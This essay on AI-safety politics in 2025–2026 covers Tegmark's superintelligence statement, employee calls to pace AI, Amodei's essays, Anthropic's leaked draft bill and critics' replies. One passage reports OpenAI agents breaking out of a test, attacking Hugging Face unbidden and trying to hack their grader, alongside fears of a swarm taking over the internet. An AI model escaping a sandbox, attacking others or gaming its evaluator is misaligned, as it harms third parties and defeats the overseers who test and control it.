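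Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, says he personally offered the statement to the chief executive of every frontier AI company in the United States, and none signed. The executives had declined to endorse a particular remedy, which nobody had asked them to do in 2023. Their refusal does not show that they no longer considered the risk grave. Amodei was still listing loss of control among AI's serious risks a year later.

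A missing signature is also hard to interpret. One reader of Tegmark's post, who had signed in 2023, would happily have signed the new statement's first clause alone, but did not want a critical decision to depend on public opinion. An OpenAI researcher refused to sign because the statement was vague. The researcher wrote that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or on what separates work on it from work on AI in general, and that a ban would probably lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret.

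Suppose a statement has three parts (a ban, a scientific condition and a public condition). If 80% of a group accepts each part, and people's opinions on one part are unrelated to their opinions on the others, only about half the group (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%) can sign the whole statement.

Tegmark defended the vagueness. He wrote that legislators and experts settled the exact wording of laws against child pornography only after people broadly agreed that there should be a ban. Another reader recalled that scientists had observed the 1975 Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA research without any law. Agreeing on a ban before defining it makes sense for people who want to build political will. But a company would have to comply with whatever definition legislators chose later, so its leaders had more reason than most signatories to want the definition first.

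### Tegmark's question and the replies

Tegmark then used the statement to distinguish people who would race to superintelligence from people who would not. In his experience, most people, including top decision-makers, had never heard of this distinction and thought one was either for AI or against it. He wrote that a key goal of the statement had been to make the distinction better known. He also thought the distinction predicted people's views on policy, with racers favouring voluntary commitments and their opponents favouring binding standards like those for medicines.

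Some readers thought he had exposed a conflict that people in the field had been hiding from themselves. One called the old arrangement a "conflationary alliance", because people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who did not had appeared to be a single group. This reader thought someone had to tell the other side plainly that their plan would kill everyone, but did not consider them immoral. Another objected to calling the racers' position a view at all, and compared it to that of statisticians who had argued that smoking did not cause cancer.

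Others feared that the post would entrench sides that need not exist. One reader found the distinction real and important but disliked a title that asked people to pick a side instead of discussing a belief. Another saw only confused people facing a hard problem, any of whom might still change their mind. This reader thought advocates of caution have the better arguments and so do well in a discussion, but are a minority and would do badly in a fight. The reader warned that more Americans had come to doubt climate change even as the evidence for it grew. Someone replied that most countries have no such partisan divide over the climate, so the comparison might hold only for American politics.

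The people who refused to pick a side wanted to seek a global agreement and still prepare for a race. Their position was coherent, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also treated it as reasonable. If Tegmark asked one of them whether to race, they would honestly have to answer that it depends on what everyone else does.

A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that many people hold positions between the camps. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. The person who ran the poll cited these figures to someone who had concluded that most of effective altruism sided with the racers. That person replied that money and influence mattered more than votes, and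 that the voters included no large donors and nobody from the main funder.

Tegmark's critics and defenders were partly answering different questions. His defenders were right that a campaigner for a ban and an executive who opposes one cannot both get what they want, and that the 2023 statement had made this easy to overlook. But Tegmark could have asked people whether they supported a ban, and on what conditions, without asking which side they were on. Nobody surveyed readers before and after the post, so we can't tell whether it made anyone's position more rigid.

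At least one company employee didn't sign for fear of hurting their career, though the OpenAI researcher doubted that anyone would suffer for signing. To get around this problem, Tegmark suggested that employees tell him privately that they would sign if a certain number of colleagues, such as five or ten, did too. If ten people will each sign only if the other nine do, all ten will stay silent when they decide separately, even though they would all sign together.

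### Company employees and Amodei call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also signed the 2023 statement, wrote that the new one would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

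The staff had asked for the means to slow AI down, which people can want without believing that it should be slowed down now. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) instead reported that they had urged the government to slow it down.

| | May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Develop the tools to pace AI development |
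| Signatories | More than 350 at launch | More than 50,000 | 1,171 company employees |
| Company leaders | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed | No chief of a US frontier company signed, according to Tegmark | OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed |

A public quarrel at Anthropic followed. Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

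That weekend Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities. He gave two reasons:

- Since about that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.
- A swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They had also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

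Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, he wrote, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn so much from today's models that even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against a 2023 pause for technical research, but a weaker one against a pause for political work, because people could have started on treaties and inspections without better models.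 In July, the employees complained that the world still had no tools for pacing AI.

The quarrels had done little visible harm to agreement about the danger. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei disagreed about whether to stay at Anthropic or how fast the company should move. None of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe, and neither did the leading figures surveyed at the February summit. Most of the people most likely to dismiss it had never belonged to the field.

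### Anthropic's draft bill

Five weeks after Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
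- The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The AI company could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result.
- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

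Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker, mainly because evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standards or obtaining a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

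Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. It also stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state rules should at least let federal rules evolve, but the draft never allowed the department to set standards for evaluators or models. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on companies' security and the risks of automated AI research.

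Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, and answers it point by point. Cimino said the draft put ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out others, such as pacing, that were still too new. He said the thresholds came from California law. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but not a standard so high that nobody ever used that power. He also said some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that left state regulation alone. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

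Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters would be permanent, so the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He granted that the thresholds had always been a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher. He wrote that complaints about the thresholds had been just as valid before, but incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had changed the balance of power.

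Part of the anger came from a change in what advocates would accept. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint in June that Obernolte and Trahan's draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Four months later, advocates were using the bill that grew out of that draft as the standard for judging Anthropic. Hashim thought the timing made Anthropic's draft particularly bad, because incidents and employee warnings over the summer had made stronger laws possible.

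### What Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for federal legislation. Lifland (2026) responded the next day for the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind Plan A, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which quoted much of the detail. Amodei's position was now much closer to that of the draft bill's critics.

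| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests models | Evaluators who register but need no licence | Government agencies, or evaluators they license |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a well-defined administrative process |
| What they can block | A model's release or use | Release, and also training and use inside the company |
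| Limits on pace | None, because the ideas were too new | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first before a much more capable model can help build later ones |

Lifland supported risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and accepted with some misgivings that the government should be able to block models. He called the essay a step in the right direction. But he wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while Amodei had repeated that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

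Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If the extra time researchers need to make superintelligence safe is shorter than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, the American companies can slow down among themselves and still finish first. If it is longer, they need an agreement with China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long.

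Lifland would use a pause to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. This is roughly the position of the people who refused to pick one of Tegmark's sides. Amodei's plan also includes attempting international coordination, so he and Lifland disagree more about how much depends on an agreement than about whether to seek one.

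Anthropic's own first steps were small. It had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and as an experiment would wait 14 days before using a new model in research on capabilities. Lifland's group estimated how much such measures would delay dangerous AI, though it warned that the figures were very uncertain:

| Measure | Median delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
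| 14-day wait before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |

The two waiting periods would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about twice as long. By these estimates, Amodei had changed his recommendations far more than Anthropic had changed the likely course of events. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei still asserted, with little argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

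### How much the conflict caused

Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. The timing fits his account. The company chiefs declined to sign a ban in October 2025, after more than two years of protests and open letters, and the calls for pacing came only after AI began to speed up. But one year's sequence of events is weak evidence, and few executives would announce that pressure from critics had changed their minds.

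Pressure from employees may also have mattered. Amodei's essay links to their July statement and takes its central phrase from it, and he published the essay within days of Coxon's resignation, which millions of people had read about. This pressure came partly from the new evidence, since the employees said they signed because the automation of AI research was approaching.

Anthropic may have had financial reasons both for and against slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can benefit if everyone slows down at once, and Trent described pacing as a "moat" for this reason. But Altman and Elon Musk also welcomed the proposal, even though their companies were behind and a slowdown might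 have kept them there. A company that delays its own models without waiting for its rivals also loses some of its lead, though six weeks is a small loss.

The draft bill is the clearest case of open criticism changing something. Within three days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. The critics' contribution to the November principles is harder to judge, because Cimino had already said that Anthropic was working out how to turn the pacing ideas into policy. Anthropic's business interests and fears probably shaped the original draft too. Hashim thought it was clearly written by a company that a capricious government had targeted and that was now focused on protecting itself.

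### Better arguments and less trust

The episode also supports the view that open conflict improves the field's thinking. A few people at Anthropic had prepared the draft for a few congressional offices, and that setting was much closer to the ones Janis studied than the field as a whole was. When outsiders read the draft, they quickly found specific faults. For example, it required a court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. Many of these critics were lawyers and policy specialists, who had been scarce in the old community. In 2022 a friend might have raised the same point with someone at Anthropic in private, and nobody else would have known whether the company had an answer.

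Conflict has also made the disagreement more precise. The signatories of the 2023 statement could avoid discussing remedies. By December 2026, Amodei and his critics were arguing about how many days a waiting period would gain, who should license evaluators and how long alignment would take. Other people can check some of those claims, and new evidence could change minds.

Critics increasingly doubted Anthropic's motives as well as its proposals. Hashim wrote that the draft made the company's claim to put safety first seem insincere, and Mowshowitz accused it of apparently putting its business interests first. Earlier in October, Transformer had quoted Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement alongside the company chiefs, as advising people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Trent treated even Amodei's call for a slowdown as part of Anthropic's marketing. If critics dismiss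 every concession this way, a company has less reason to make one, and its researchers have less reason to expect outsiders to read their evidence fairly.

Some of that distrust was reasonable. In O'Connor and Weatherall's models, people go wrong when they discount evidence merely because its source disagrees with them. Advocates had a better reason to discount Anthropic's public promises, since the company had called for more caution in September while circulating a bill weaker than the one already before Congress. Cimino may be right that the draft translated older ideas, but people who had relied on Anthropic to ask for strong laws still learned that it would settle for weaker ones.

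Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would partly address this problem, because it would let outsiders check what a company does without trusting its leaders. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Lifland supports the idea, and critics of the draft bill objected to how evaluators would qualify, not to having them. Karpf would probably ask who chooses the evaluators, since he rejects letting the industry police itself.

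Amodei names METR as an example of an evaluator, and METR has close ties to the AI companies and to the field's main funder. Its staff may be willing to report that a company has broken its promises, but they are less well placed to notice a mistake that the company shares with the rest of the old community.
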